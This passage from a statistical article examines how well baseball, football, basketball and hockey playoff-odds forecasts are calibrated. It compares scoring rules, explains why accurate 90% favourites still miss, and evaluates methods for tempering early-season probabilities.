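|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March/April | .170 | .168 | .204 | .194 | .187 |
| May | .142 | .144 | .160 | .169 | .172 |
| June | .123 | .128 | .132 | .164 | .182 |
| July | .124 | .124 | .132 | .186 | .187 |
| August | .100 | .110 | .107 | .155 | .187 |
| September/October | .074 | .079 | .077 | .142 | .180 |
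| All months | .118 | .123 | .138 | .160 | .172 |

In April, all three modes did better than giving every team the league-wide share of playoff places, which would have scored about .23. The projections beat coin-flip mode by 16% in March and April but were 1.4% worse than season-to-date mode. From May they matched or beat it, and by August they were well ahead. In the last two months, season-to-date mode did slightly worse than coin-flip mode. One reader suggested that it misses the roster changes teams make at the trade deadline.

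When a team's season-to-date and projection-based playoff odds differed by 10 percentage points or more in April, the season-to-date odds were slightly more accurate. In August and September, the projection-based odds had 17% and 21% less squared error, respectively, based on 127 cases in which a team's odds for a month differed that much.

Early in the year the difference is too small to separate the two modes. Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating probability forecasts*, give a formula for the uncertainty in such comparisons. For Brier scores, it depends on how far apart the two forecasts are and on how uncertain the outcomes were. There were about 300 team-seasons with games in March and April. If the modes typically differed by 10 points, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about .005, more than twice the observed gap of .002. The fair reading is a tie. By the same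 formula, the gap in disputed cases late in the season is two to three standard errors, assuming a typical disagreement of 15 to 20 points. (Some teams appear in both August and September, so the true uncertainty is larger.)

### Why the early verdict changed

The tie was a much weaker result for the projections than in 2021, when they had seemed to have a large lead in March and April. Their average error then was .289, against .334 for season-to-date mode and .412 for the coin flip. Clemens had measured the mean absolute error, which does not square the gap between forecast and outcome. He chose it partly because it penalizes models that avoid definite predictions.

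It punishes them even when they are right to avoid them. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is p, the expected absolute error is

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

The first term is the error when the event happens, weighted by its chance of happening, and the second is the error when it doesn't, weighted by the chance of that. As p rises, the total changes at a constant rate of 1 − 2q. That rate is negative when q is above 50%, so the best forecast is 100%, and positive when q is below 50%, so the best forecast is 0%. Statisticians call a score proper if a forecaster can't improve the expected result by giving a figure other than the true chance. Lai and colleagues note that the absolute error is not proper.

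The Brier score passes it. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, gives its expected value as p² − 2pq + q, which is lowest when p equals q. Any other forecast adds exactly (p − q)². For a team with a true chance of 70%, the two measures compare like this:

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .50 | .25 |
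| 70% (the true chance) | .42 | .21 |
| 90% | .34 | .25 |
| 100% | .30 | .30 |

Claiming certainty has the worst Brier score of the four, and a forecast 20 points too high worsens the score as much as one 20 points too low.

Teams given less than a 5% chance in the first 60 days qualified 3.5% of the time. If each had a true chance of 3.5%, a forecast of 1.3% would have an expected absolute error of .047, while the correct forecast of 3.5% would have a larger one, .068. The exaggeration that the supplement had found therefore improved the projections' score on the 2021 measure. Season-to-date mode scored worse because it rarely gave extreme odds so early.

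The two studies can also be combined to test for overconfidence. If a forecast equals the true chance p, its expected absolute error is 2p(1 − p), twice its expected Brier score of p(1 − p). If forecasts are too extreme, the absolute error falls below twice the Brier score. In March and April, season-to-date mode has an absolute error of .334 against a doubled Brier score of .336, and the coin flip has .412 against .408. Both pairs are almost equal, as they should be for calibrated forecasts. The projections have .289 against .340, a gap in the direction that overconfidence would produce.

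That comparison is imperfect because the first study ends in 2020 and the second in 2024. In July all three modes fall short by about .03, which suggests that the difference in seasons can produce a gap by itself. But in March and April only the projections fall short, by .051. The Opening Day table, which takes both measures from the same forecasts, shows a similar shortfall of about .043.

Changing to the Brier score corrected the ranking, but it is not very sensitive to overconfidence. Exaggerating a chance by four points adds only .0016 to the score. Hoessly stresses that a low score doesn't prove calibration, since the score also depends on how predictable the outcomes were. Nor is a slightly worse score proof of overconfidence. When Clemens later pulled the finished FanGraphs odds towards the league average, their Brier scores didn't improve, though mixing in season-to-date odds helped.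 The projections' early errors may therefore come partly from which teams they favoured, as well as from how strongly.

### Certainty that comes from the preseason

The FanGraphs record suggests that extreme April odds have a cause other than overreaction to a hot or cold start. Clemens judged the projections mode too certain, even though it barely reacts to a few weeks of results. Season-to-date mode reacts much more, but the comparison above shows no sign that it is overconfident. This is probably because it still includes the previous season's statistics at that stage, which Cha's model didn't.

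The Opening Day table predates every game of the season, so early results could not have inflated its odds. Any excess certainty in those forecasts came from the estimates of team strength or from how the simulation used them.

Clemens mentions that the estimates can be wrong because of misjudged playing time, players returning from long absences, injuries, and rookies who play better than expected. FanGraphs' fixed-strength simulation left all of these out. If the Opening Day odds included the uncertainty about team strength implied by the ZiPS forecasts (about .042), with the number of playoff places kept fixed, the expected number of qualifiers would rise from 5.6 to between 9 and 10 among the 79 written-off teams and fall from 13.2 to about 12 among the 14 strongest favourites. In fact, 13 of the written-off teams and 11 of the favourites qualified, so treating strength as known could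 explain roughly half of the overconfidence or a little more.

### How much evidence there is

The forty thousand forecasts cover only 210 team-seasons, so many of them share an outcome. If a team sits at 92% for three weeks and then misses the playoffs, the table counts that one miss as about 20 failures. An early check on FanGraphs' community pages used daily odds from the 2014 season alone, and a reader immediately pointed out this problem. Clemens gave the same warning about his own monthly charts in the supplement.

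The pooled bin from 90% to 95% contains 1,211 forecasts, and its teams qualified 3.2 percentage points less often than predicted. The forecasts are not independent, because many are for the same team on different days, and most playoff teams pass through that range only once or twice on their way to clinching. Independent forecasts would give a standard error of about 0.7 points, which would make the gap conclusive. If about 80 team-seasons supplied the 1,211 forecasts, the standard error is closer to 3 points, and the gap is about what chance would produce. The standard error could be even larger, since teams that stay in the range for weeks contribute more forecasts than those that pass through in a day.

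For early forecasts above 90%, the Opening Day figures are the cleanest evidence, because each team appears once per season. Eleven of 14 qualified, or 79%, against an average forecast of 94.6%. The standard error of that 79% is

√(.79 × .21 / 14) ≈ .11

or 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 95%, so it just includes the forecast. If the odds had been exactly right, three or more misses would still have happened about 4% of the time. And the next group down, from 70% to 90%, did slightly better than forecast. Counting every day of April would turn the 14 forecasts into about 420 and cut the calculated standard error to 2 points, while adding at most a few new outcomes.

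Measuring a true rate of 90% with a standard error of 3 points takes about 100 independent forecasts. At 14 every six seasons, collecting that many would take more than 40 seasons.

The evidence is stronger at the bottom of the table. Of the 79 teams given odds below 20%, 13 qualified. If the odds had been right, the expected number would have been 5.6, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so 13 is more than three standard deviations too high. A test of the whole table, proposed by David Spiegelhalter in 1986 and described by Lai and colleagues, gives a similar result. It compares the forecasts' Brier score with the score expected if the probabilities were right. For the Opening Day bins, the difference is about three standard errors in the direction of overconfidence.

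Lai and colleagues object that no forecaster is perfect, so every set of forecasts will fail that test given enough data. This hardly applies to 180 forecasts. They also object that the test assumes independence, which these forecasts lack because teams compete for the same places. Ten teams qualified in each of these seasons, so the seven or so extra places that went to teams given little chance had to come from teams with better odds. The surplus at the bottom of the table and the shortfalls higher up are therefore partly the same events counted twice. The 2025 study isn't independent confirmation either, since it includes the six seasons in the Opening Day table.

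Random variation also limits what the overall scores can show. Hoessly simulated perfect forecasts of 300 events with true chances spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The median Brier score was .167, and 95% fell between .144 and .190. The March and April forecasts are a very similar case, with about 300 team-seasons and a score of .170, so that score alone is compatible with perfect forecasts.

### Other sports

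No one seems to have published a comparable month-by-month check of playoff odds for American football, basketball or hockey. Published checks of football forecasts mostly cover single games.

The closest evidence comes from basketball. *Predicting NBA Playoff Berths* (Shalloway, 2021) compared playoff odds from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on one date in each of five seasons. Over 145 team-seasons, FiveThirtyEight had a Brier score of .143 and the betting markets had .139. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −.045 to .053, wider than necessary because the test treated the two sets of forecasts as unrelated even though they covered the same teams. Pairing the forecasts would narrow the interval to about .015 on either side, which is still far more than the difference of .004.

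FiveThirtyEight's score ranged from .082 to .204 in individual seasons. The comparison uses only one date per season, so it can't show whether FiveThirtyEight's odds were more overconfident early than late. The site released its daily NBA playoff odds as a data file, so anyone with a copy could run the monthly test.

In *Predicting Which Teams Will Make the NBA Playoffs*, Elmore complained that ESPN and FiveThirtyEight published playoff forecasts without making clear how well they performed. He built his own model from a team's record, its average margin and whether it had made the playoffs the year before. He fitted it to 300 team-seasons chosen at random, tested it on the other 117, and repeated this 1,000 times. After 10 games the model classified 79.9% of teams correctly, compared with 71.5% for the current standings. After 20 games both were about 81% accurate, and after 60 the standings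 were more accurate than the model, at 90.7% to 88.1%.

Those figures support the earlier finding that basketball records become informative quickly, but they don't measure calibration. Elmore counted a team as a predicted qualifier if its probability was above 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same, and a badly overconfident model could score as well as a calibrated one.

The evidence for hockey is even more limited. The Hockey News' *Evaluating our pre season standings projections* grades a preseason model by its error in standings points, which averaged 9.9 per team, the lowest of the ten forecasts it compared. That error doesn't measure the accuracy of playoff probabilities. The Hockey News' *Why good start is so critical* lists how often teams made the playoffs from each place in the standings at the end of each month, starting with the 1993–94 season. Teams in 15th place in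 the Eastern Conference after October qualified 8.3% of the time. A forecaster who routinely gave such teams a 1% chance would appear overconfident, but nobody appears to have compared hockey's published odds with those rates.

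## Why accurate forecasts also produce 90% favourites that miss

Even when playoff forecasts are accurate, about 2 in every 100 teams given a 98% chance in May will miss the playoffs. People often judge the odds by their most memorable failures instead of by calibration tables, so one such miss makes the forecast look overconfident.

### The reach-and-miss rule

An accurate probability, like an Elo rating that passes Silver's test, should not rise or fall on average. It still moves as results come in, but the possible rises and falls cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

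A bet shows what follows from this. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a team qualifies, and its price always matches the team's current probability. Someone buys it for 40 cents and plans to sell if the price reaches 90 cents. If the price moves in small steps, the buyer either sells for exactly 90 cents or ends up with a worthless ticket. The price is fair, so the buyer must get back 40 cents on average, and the chance of selling is therefore 40/90, or 44.4%. One in ten teams that reach 90% then miss, so the chance of doing both is 4.4%. For a team that starts at p, the chance of reaching x and then missing is

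(p/x)(1 − x)

If all 30 baseball teams start with a 40% chance of making the playoffs, an average of 1.33 teams a season reach 90% and then miss. Real teams start with different chances, but the average depends only on the sum of those chances, which is always 12, the number of playoff places. Teams that start above 90% are an exception. They miss less often than the formula gives, so 1.33 is slightly too high.

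*Fluctuations of Martingales and Winning Probabilities of Game Contestants* (Aldous and Shkolnikov, 2012) covers contests with one winner. If every contestant's chance of winning starts at or below b, an average of 1/b contestants will reach b at some point, however the information arrives. With 12 playoff places, the average is 12/b, so about 13.3 teams reach 90% each season on average.

The same reasoning applies to teams that fall to a low probability and then qualify. These teams are more common than favourites that miss, because 18 teams miss each year and only 12 qualify.

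| Threshold | Reach it and miss, per season | Opposite threshold | Fall to it and qualify, per season |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.33 | 10% | 2.00 |
| 95% | 0.63 | 5% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 1% | 0.18 |

Large jumps in a forecast lower these numbers, so the rule gives an upper limit instead of an exact average. A team that jumps from 85% to 95% has passed 90%, but its chance of missing is only 5%. A team can also go straight from 60% to 100% by winning on the last day, without having a forecast of 90%.

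Jumps matter more in football, where each game is a larger part of the season. The NFL (2021) simulated 10,000 seasons and found that 3–0 teams qualified 76% of the time. A win in the fourth game raised that to 85%, and a loss lowered it to 67%. With 14 playoff places, the rule allows an average of up to 1.6 teams a season to reach 90% and then miss. If teams' probabilities average 93% when they first pass 90%, the limit falls to about 1.05.

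### The famous misses

Clemens listed some of the worst misses from 2014 to 2020 in his 2021 study for FanGraphs. The Washington Nationals had a 98.3% chance of making the playoffs after starting the 2015 season 27–18, but went 56–61 the rest of the way and missed. The Oakland Athletics qualified in 2018 after a 5–10 start had left them at 2.9%, and the Texas Rangers qualified in 2015 after falling to 0.5% early in the season.

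A team with an accurate 98.3% forecast has a one-in-59 chance of missing the playoffs. Teams filled 76 playoff places in those seven seasons, so accurate forecasts would have produced, on average, up to 1.3 teams that reached 98.3% and missed. The Nationals were the only one. Teams missed the playoffs 134 times, so accurate forecasts would also have produced, on average, up to 0.7 teams that qualified after falling to 0.5% and up to four that qualified after falling to 2.9%. The Rangers were the only team to qualify after falling as low as 0.5%, and the Athletics' recovery from 2.9% was not especially unusual.

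These cases seem more damning than they are because people choose them after they know the result. They first pick a team that defied its odds, and then the day when its odds were most wrong. Clemens' tables contain 2,311 daily forecasts between 98% and just under 100%, and only one was for a team that missed the playoffs, the Nationals. People quote the figure from that one day.

Choosing the peak afterwards makes a large difference. *The Blown Lead Paradox* gives the chance that a team's probability reached x at some point, given that it eventually failed:

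p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)/x

If forecasts are accurate, about 16% of teams that start at 90% and miss the playoffs will have reached 98.3% at some point. That is nine times the 1.7% chance of missing that a 98.3% forecast implies.

The famous cases are therefore not evidence that the odds were overconfident. The Opening Day record, which includes every team, is better evidence.

### Testing whole forecast paths

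A fair test can also use the first day on which a team reaches a threshold, because anyone can identify that day at the time, while the peak is only known later. *The Blown Lead Paradox*, first posted in January 2026 and revised in August, applies both measures to single games. It uses ESPN's live win probabilities from 1,848 NFL games and 8,276 NBA games in the 2018 to 2024 regular seasons.

A single game is a contest for one place, so the reach-and-miss rule gives a chance of (1 − x)/x that the eventual loser's forecast chance of winning was x or higher at some point, provided neither team started above x. With accurate forecasts, the loser would therefore have reached 90% in 11% of games. In November 2019, the Chicago Bulls reached 96.9% against the Los Angeles Lakers and lost. With accurate forecasts, a team would reach at least 96.9% and lose in 3.2% of games.

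The study compared each losing team's peak win probability with the peaks that accurate forecasts would produce from the same starting odds. If the forecasts were accurate, at most 5% of games should have had a peak in the highest 5% of those expected. In the NBA, 6.3% did, an excess of 1.3 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 2.3). In the NFL, 4.5% did, and a test of all the NFL peaks together found no sign of overconfidence.

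The first crossings give a more direct comparison:

| League | First reached | Losses implied by the odds | Actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 90% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| NBA | 95% | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| NBA | 99% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| NFL | 90% | 7.6% | 8.5% |
| NFL | 95% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| NFL | 99% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

All three NBA gaps are too large to put down to chance, but in the NFL only the gap at 99% is. The NFL forecasts could still be mildly overconfident, because jumps make extreme peaks rarer and so could let such forecasts pass the peak test. The first crossings allow for jumps by using the probability a team landed on, and by that measure the NFL forecasts were slightly too confident at every threshold.

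A conventional calibration check of the same NBA games showed clear errors in only 2 of 196 combinations of game time and probability. Forecasts can therefore look accurate at fixed times and still produce too many collapses.

### The test for excessive movement

Overconfident forecasts also tend to move too much, because they go to extremes and then have to come back. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a test for this. It defines movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For accurate probabilities, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

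The proof takes one line of algebra. If a probability changes from a to b, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(b − a)² − [a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] = (2a − 1)(a − b)

An accurate probability doesn't rise or fall on average, so the average of b is a, and the right-hand side averages zero.

Suppose a team must win both of its last two games to qualify and has an even chance in each. Its playoff probability starts at 25%, so its uncertainty is .25 × .75 = .1875.

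| Results | Playoff probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Win, win | 25% → 50% → 100% | .3125 |
| Win, loss | 25% → 50% → 0% | .3125 |
| Loss, then either result | 25% → 0% → 0% | .0625 |

The team wins the first game half the time, so the average movement is also .1875. If a forecaster overreacts to the first win and raises the team's chances to 80% instead of 50%, the average movement rises to .3525, nearly twice what it should be.

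The test needs many forecasts, because even accurate ones can move a lot or very little in a single season. No single team's odds are enough to show that a forecaster's odds move too little. The test also can't detect an error in a move that starts from exactly 50%, because 2a − 1 is then zero.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people who had forecast geopolitical events, and found that their forecasts moved 20% too much. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half. On the betting exchange Betfair, odds moved about 5% too much during sports matches, but excluding very small trades reduced this to 1%.

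FanGraphs' win probabilities during baseball games moved about 7% too little, even though they were well calibrated. They were based on the results of past games in similar situations, and they may have moved too little because such a method can use a detail of the score at one point and ignore it later. A failed movement test therefore shows that something is wrong with the updating, but not necessarily that the forecasts are overconfident. Neither this study nor *The Blown Lead Paradox* tested playoff odds, but both methods would work on an archive of daily odds.

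### When an early extreme is justified

Some teams do have a 90% chance early in the season, and one reason is strong evidence from before it started. The 14–6 baseball team has a 67% chance of reaching 87 wins if its record is the only information about it. If preseason projections had put its strength at .580, with a standard deviation of .042, the same start would give it an estimated strength of .595 and a 93% chance, even after allowing for the remaining uncertainty about its strength. That standard deviation is about the uncertainty that the ZiPS forecasts imply.

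Playoff probabilities are also higher when more teams qualify. In the NFL simulations, 3–0 teams made the playoffs 76% of the time, but they won their division only 51% of the time and finished first in their conference only 20%.

The 2026 San Francisco 49ers had both advantages and a large share of the wins they needed. They started 6–0, and Knowles (2026) reported in *Playoffs?* that the analysis site FTN gave them a 99.5% chance of making the playoffs. Only three teams had started 6–0 and missed the playoffs since the league merged with a rival in 1970. Two of them, Washington in 1978 and Minnesota in 2003, would have qualified under today's rules. The third, the 2009 Denver Broncos, led their division by three and a half games before losing eight of their last ten and finishing ninth in their conference.

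Those three misses don't give a failure rate without the total number of 6–0 teams. In an older Bleacher Report count, starting in 1990, when 12 teams qualified each year, 36 of the 40 teams that began 5–0 made the playoffs.

If ten wins are enough to qualify, a 6–0 team needs only four more from 11 games. Even an average team would win that many 89% of the time. A 14–6 baseball team that needs 87 wins to qualify is still 73 short, and an average team would win that many of the remaining games only about 40% of the time.

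Shrinking the 6–0 record with football's k of 13, and allowing for the remaining uncertainty, gives a playoff probability of about 97%. This fits the NFL simulations, in which 4–0 teams missed the playoffs 15% of the time and 8–0 teams about 1%. The record alone therefore justifies a very high probability, but not 99.5%.

The rest has to come from other evidence that the team was strong. FTN's odds use DVOA, a rating that compares a team's success on each play with the league average and adjusts for the opponent. By the same calculation, a 99.5% chance requires an estimated strength of about .750, with a standard deviation of .08. That is about two standard deviations above an average NFL team, but *Stats say 49ers one of the best-ever 4-0 teams* (Schatz, 2026) had already placed the 49ers among teams that strong. The Minnesota Vikings also started 6–0 in 2026, yet *Where the 2026 Vikings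 rank among worst 6-0 NFL teams ever* (Schatz, 2026) discussed them as one of the weakest teams to do so. An accurate forecast would have given the two teams different chances despite their identical records.

By the end of November the 49ers were 10–1. Knowles (2026), in *Week 13 Playoff Scenarios*, put their chance of reaching the playoffs above 75% even if they forfeited every remaining game. The published odds rounded to 100.0%, although the team had not yet secured a place. They beat the New York Giants on 6 December to reach 11–1. According to Niner Noise's *It'll be almost impossible to unseat 49ers in NFC West lead* (2026), that left them four games clear in their division with five to play, and beating the Los Angeles Rams next would secure the division title.

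## Ways to temper early probabilities, and how well they worked

A good correction lowers the 90% forecasts that come from a lucky start or a misjudged roster, and leaves alone those that good evidence supports. Forecasters can change the estimates of team strength before the simulation starts, or adjust the playoff probabilities after it ends. Changing the strength estimates can separate two teams that would otherwise get the same probability, which a later adjustment usually can't do because it uses only the final probability.

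### Starting from something better than .500

Shrinkage moves a record towards .500, which is the best starting guess only when nothing else is known about the team. Most systems in use start from a more accurate prior, which should get more weight. If player projections typically miss a team's true strength by .042, as the ZiPS forecasts imply, a projection should count as much as about 142 games of results (0.25/.042²), compared with 83 for the .500 guess. The record then gets 12% of the weight after 20 games and 26% after 50.

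In past seasons the record deserved even less. FanGraphs' *The Meaning of a Team’s 50-Game Record* used preseason projections from 2005 to 2016 to find the formula that best predicted how teams played after their 50th game:

rest of season = .038 + .125 × record + .800 × projection

By this formula, a team with a .500 projection that starts 30–20 will play about .513 from then on. The 25 teams that most exceeded their projections were projected to play .480 on average. They played .623 over the first 50 games and .506 afterwards.

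It isn't clear why the record counted for only half as much as the shrinkage formula suggests. The projections were about as accurate as ZiPS implies. They explained 28% of the variation in rest-of-season records, while perfect knowledge of every team's strength would explain a little under 60%. The gap implies a typical error of about .04 in projected strength.

Betting markets supply another prior. The Ringer's *How Much Should You Believe in the Early NBA Standings?* (2021) compared preseason betting lines with results for 565 NBA teams. After 10 games, the lines explained 54% of the variation in results over the rest of the season, and teams' records so far explained 37%. Records overtook the lines by game 25, and point differential overtook them by game 18. The betting line is still useful at those points, since two equally good predictors usually do better together than either does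 alone.

The tenth of NBA teams that most exceeded their betting lines won 77% of their first 10 games, when the lines implied 49%. They won 55% of their remaining games. About a fifth of the surplus lasted, so the line deserves as much weight as about 37 games of results. Basketball's k of 9, which applies when only a team's record is known, would have kept about half of the surplus.

ESPN's Football Power Index bases its preseason NFL ratings mainly on betting-market win totals, adjusted for schedule, and then updates them with each team's performance, according to 6abc's *NFL Football Power Index* (2025). Paine's *2025 NFL Power Ratings and Projections* (2026) describes ratings that combine current results with a prior built from three past seasons and from betting and prediction markets.

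Elo systems carry over last season's ratings. In Silver's football version, which Paine reprinted, each rating moves a third of the way to the average between seasons, so a team that finished at 1800 starts the next year at 1700. Each game then removes roughly 6% of last season's remaining influence for a team near the average, given a K-factor of 20 and the multiplier for margin of victory. About three-quarters of that influence remains after four games and a third after 17.

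Baseball-Reference instead rates each team on its last 100 games, including games from the previous year. After 20 games, 80 of the 100 come from the previous year, and after 100 games none do. A result can therefore move a team's rating twice, once when it enters the window and again when it drops out. The New York Yankees went 8–6 between 20 April and 4 May 2024. Their forecast winning percentage for the remaining games rose from .471 to .498 in that time, probably in large part because 14 games from the previous summer had dropped out. Their playoff probability rose from 23.1% to 47.8%.

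### How a prior can be too certain

A good prior reduces the error in estimated strength, but the simulation still has to include the remaining error. The Baseball-Reference (2024) simulation apparently leaves it out. In its odds for 20 April 2024, the 90% ranges for final win totals are 18 to 21 wins wide, which is what luck alone would produce over the remaining games. Even the best use of a 100-game record leaves enough uncertainty to make the range about 26 wins wide.

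The four teams above 90% that day all qualified. But according to the final standings at Baseball Reference, the Seattle Mariners missed the playoffs after being given an 85.0% chance, as did the Chicago Cubs at 78.9%, while the Yankees, at 23.1%, finished with the best record in their league. The Brier score for all 30 teams was .169. If the probabilities had been right, it would have averaged .120, with a standard deviation of .03. This suggests overconfidence, but one season isn't enough to establish it.

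Player projections leave similar room for error. Before the 2026 season, FanGraphs projected 88 wins for the Mariners, the fourth-best team in its rankings. By late August they were 64–70, according to *5 postseason dark horses* (2026), a winning percentage .065 below the projected pace. If projections were exact, luck would still make about one team in eight miss by at least that much in either direction. With a typical projection error of .042, more than one team in four would miss by as much.

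A model can also rely on its prior for too long. Johnsson suspected this in *A Simple Improvement to FiveThirtyEight’s NBA Elo Model*, after FiveThirtyEight gave the Utah Jazz a 93% playoff chance in January 2019, when their record was 20–21. That forecast came from the site's more elaborate system, but he tested the idea on its simpler Elo ratings. He made K, which sets how much each game changes a rating, larger at the start of each season and let it decay. Over 11,578 games from 2010 to 2018, the new version predicted slightly better overall but slightly worse in three of the nine seasons.

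The gain is weak evidence that a faster start helps, because Johnsson chose the settings on the same games he used for the comparison and changed the home advantage at the same time. The Jazz won 30 of their remaining 41 games and qualified comfortably.

### Adjusting the finished probabilities

FanGraphs publishes its simulated playoff probabilities without adjusting them. Clemens acknowledged in his 2025 review for FanGraphs that a rule against early certainty could help, but the site prefers to keep the calculation simple.

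The crudest rule is a cap, which turns anything above, say, 98% into 98% and anything below 2% into 2%. A pull towards the average moves every team the same fraction of the way to 40%, the league-wide share of playoff places. Logistic recalibration squeezes the log-odds instead. If p is the original probability and q the adjusted one,

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p)

where logit(p) means the log-odds of p. A b below 1 brings both ends towards the middle, and a moves every team up or down together.

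Medical statisticians use the same formula, and b is the calibration slope that Luijken and colleagues measured. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart disease model whose slope was 0.63 when other researchers tested it on new patients in Austria. *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) fits a and b separately for each diagnosis. A playoff forecaster would fit them separately for each month, because April's odds need a different correction from September's.

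Fitting the formula to FanGraphs' Opening Day odds from 2014 to 2019, using the five groups of teams in the earlier table, gives a b of about 0.6, with a standard error of 0.1, and an a of about −0.25. A published 95% has log-odds of 2.94. Multiplying by 0.6 and subtracting 0.25 gives 1.52, or a probability of 82%. The same calculation turns a published 5% into 12%.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend estimating only the calibration slope and intercept in small samples. For a full calibration curve, they cite a minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without it. With 12 qualifiers a year and one forecast per team each season, it would take 17 seasons to collect 200 qualifiers.

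The adjusted chances must also add up to the number of playoff places, six in each league. Pulling the chances towards the true average keeps the total unchanged, but capping them can change it. Limits of 2% and 98% on the FanGraphs odds for 30 April 2025 would have raised the total by 0.07 of a place. Recalibration can also miss the total, and the −0.25 above suits seasons with ten places, not twelve.

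One remedy is to keep b and choose a new a that restores the total. Rosenman and Olivella (2021), in *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates*, study this "logit shift" for making predictions about individual voters match the vote count. They prove that it closely approximates the exact answer for large groups, and their simulations used 1,000 voters. The approximation is rougher in a league of 15 teams, and it doesn't guarantee that each division sends at least one team. Correcting team strength instead avoids these problems, because every simulated season still follows the qualifying rules.

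### Clemens's experiments

Days after he found the early odds overconfident, Clemens tested several corrections for FanGraphs, using the odds from 2014 to 2024. The first pulled each probability towards the average, strongly in April and not at all by the end of the season. He used separate averages for seasons with 10, 12 and 16 playoff places. This correction didn't improve the Brier score.

Caps did no better. He tried a fixed cap and floor, then had a computer find the best pair for each month. The best choice was no cap or floor in every month except April, when it was a floor of 2% and a cap of 98%. Over a whole season, making forecasts less extreme can even make them less accurate. In FanGraphs' daily data from 2014 to 2020, teams with odds of 96% to 97% qualified 99.4% of the time, so lowering those forecasts would have made them worse.

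The April odds may still have been overconfident despite these failures, because correcting a small exaggeration would barely change the Brier score. If every forecast was 10% further from the average than it should have been, and the odds were as spread out as those of 30 April 2025, the correction would lower a Brier score of .170 by less than .001. If the right slope was as low as 0.6, the correction would lower the score by about .005. Clemens's result therefore suggests that 0.6 is too strong a correction for April as a whole, although chance could hide a gain of that size.

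He had more success when he blended the projections with season-to-date odds. For each month, he used the blend that had the lowest Brier score in earlier seasons, so that the weights couldn't be fitted to the season being predicted. The weights for 2019, for example, came from 2014 to 2018.

The blend cut squared error by 5% in March and April, 3% in May and 2% over the whole year. When he used all 11 seasons, the best blend gave the projections 54% of the weight in March and April, 62% in May, about 70% in June and July, and practically 100% from August. His rule of thumb is to start with 60% projections and 40% season-to-date odds, and to move towards projections alone as the season goes on. Unlike a cap, a blend lowers a 98% forecast noticeably only if the two methods disagree.

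Clemens's Bayesian version compares each team's record with its projected winning percentage. It changes the odds more when the gap is larger and the team has played more games. It also accounts for how the rest of the league has done and keeps the teams' odds adding up to the correct total. He again trained it only on past seasons, using 2014 to 2017 to choose the settings for 2018 and doing the same for later years.

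In March and April, the Bayesian odds did better than either of the other two sets of odds or any blend of them. By August they were worse than the plain projections, and over the whole season they reduced squared error by only about 1%. Clemens then tried a hybrid that used the Bayesian odds until the All-Star break in mid-July and the projections afterwards. Its yearly Brier score was below .110, compared with .118 for the projections alone.

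The midseason switch is the weakest part of the test, and Clemens wasn't sure it was good science. He added it after seeing the Bayesian odds fail late in the year, so he tested the rule on the same seasons that had led him to it. The idea is still reasonable, because projections account for players a team acquires at the trade deadline, while its earlier record doesn't.

The size of the improvement is harder to trust. Clemens said the hybrid improved on his previous best by a further 2%, but two successive cuts of 2% would lower .118 only to about .113. The discrepancy may arise because he could score the Bayesian odds only from 2018, while the .118 covers every season from 2014.

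### Selective changes and uniform squeezing

Clemens also published his Bayesian odds for 30 April 2025. The table compares some of them with the original odds and with logistic recalibration. The recalibration uses the Opening Day slope of 0.6 and sets the intercept, a, to −0.03 so that the National League teams' chances add up to six.

| Team | FanGraphs | Recalibrated | Bayesian | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
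| Los Angeles Dodgers | 98.2% | 91.4% | 87.1% | Yes |
| New York Mets | 86.7% | 74.9% | 86.9% | No |
| Atlanta Braves | 68.8% | 60.9% | 50.7% | No |
| Philadelphia Phillies | 67.8% | 60.2% | 58.3% | Yes |
| Milwaukee Brewers | 28.4% | 35.7% | 38.3% | Yes |
| Cincinnati Reds | 12.0% | 22.6% | 23.6% | Yes |

Recalibration never changes the order of the teams. The Braves and Phillies had nearly the same odds, so it changed their odds by nearly the same amount. The Bayesian method lowered the Braves' odds by almost twice as much, because they had started badly, and put them below the Phillies. It did not change the Mets' odds. The Dodgers' chance fell by 11 points because, although they had started well, so had the rest of their division. The Reds' and Brewers' odds rose after most of their division had a good April.

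Over all 30 teams, recalibration would have lowered the Brier score from .192 to .185, about half the improvement that the Bayesian changes made. Recalibration's gain depended on the tiebreaker between the Reds and the Mets. If the Mets had qualified, recalibration would have worsened the score from .142 to .150, while the Bayesian odds would still have improved it.

A month later the Bayesian odds had lost their advantage. For 31 May, their Brier score works out to .205, against .202 for the original odds. The Bayesian adjustment had raised the Tampa Bay Rays' odds from 36.5% to 55.5%, but they missed the playoffs. It had lowered the Phillies' odds from 90.5% to 72.8%, but they won their division. Two dates from one season are limited evidence, but the pattern fits Clemens's finding that the method helps most in April.

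### The cost of correcting too much

Tempering a probability too much can make it less accurate than leaving it overconfident. If a team's true chance is 95%, publishing 99% adds .0016 to the expected Brier score, while publishing 85% adds .0100. Davenport's widest random draw for Baseball Prospectus probably overcorrected, since it left the 2004 White Sox more than 10 points too low.

Some forecasts need the opposite correction. Guthrie and Franck (2023), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, applied logistic recalibration to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 868 hockey games. The best slope was 1.40, so the forecasts were, if anything, too cautious. Recalibrating them widened their range from 26–78% to 18–84%, but improved the Brier score only from .236 to .235. This result is a reason to measure the slope before assuming that it is below 1, although it doesn't show that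 hockey's playoff odds are too cautious, because the forecasts were for single games.

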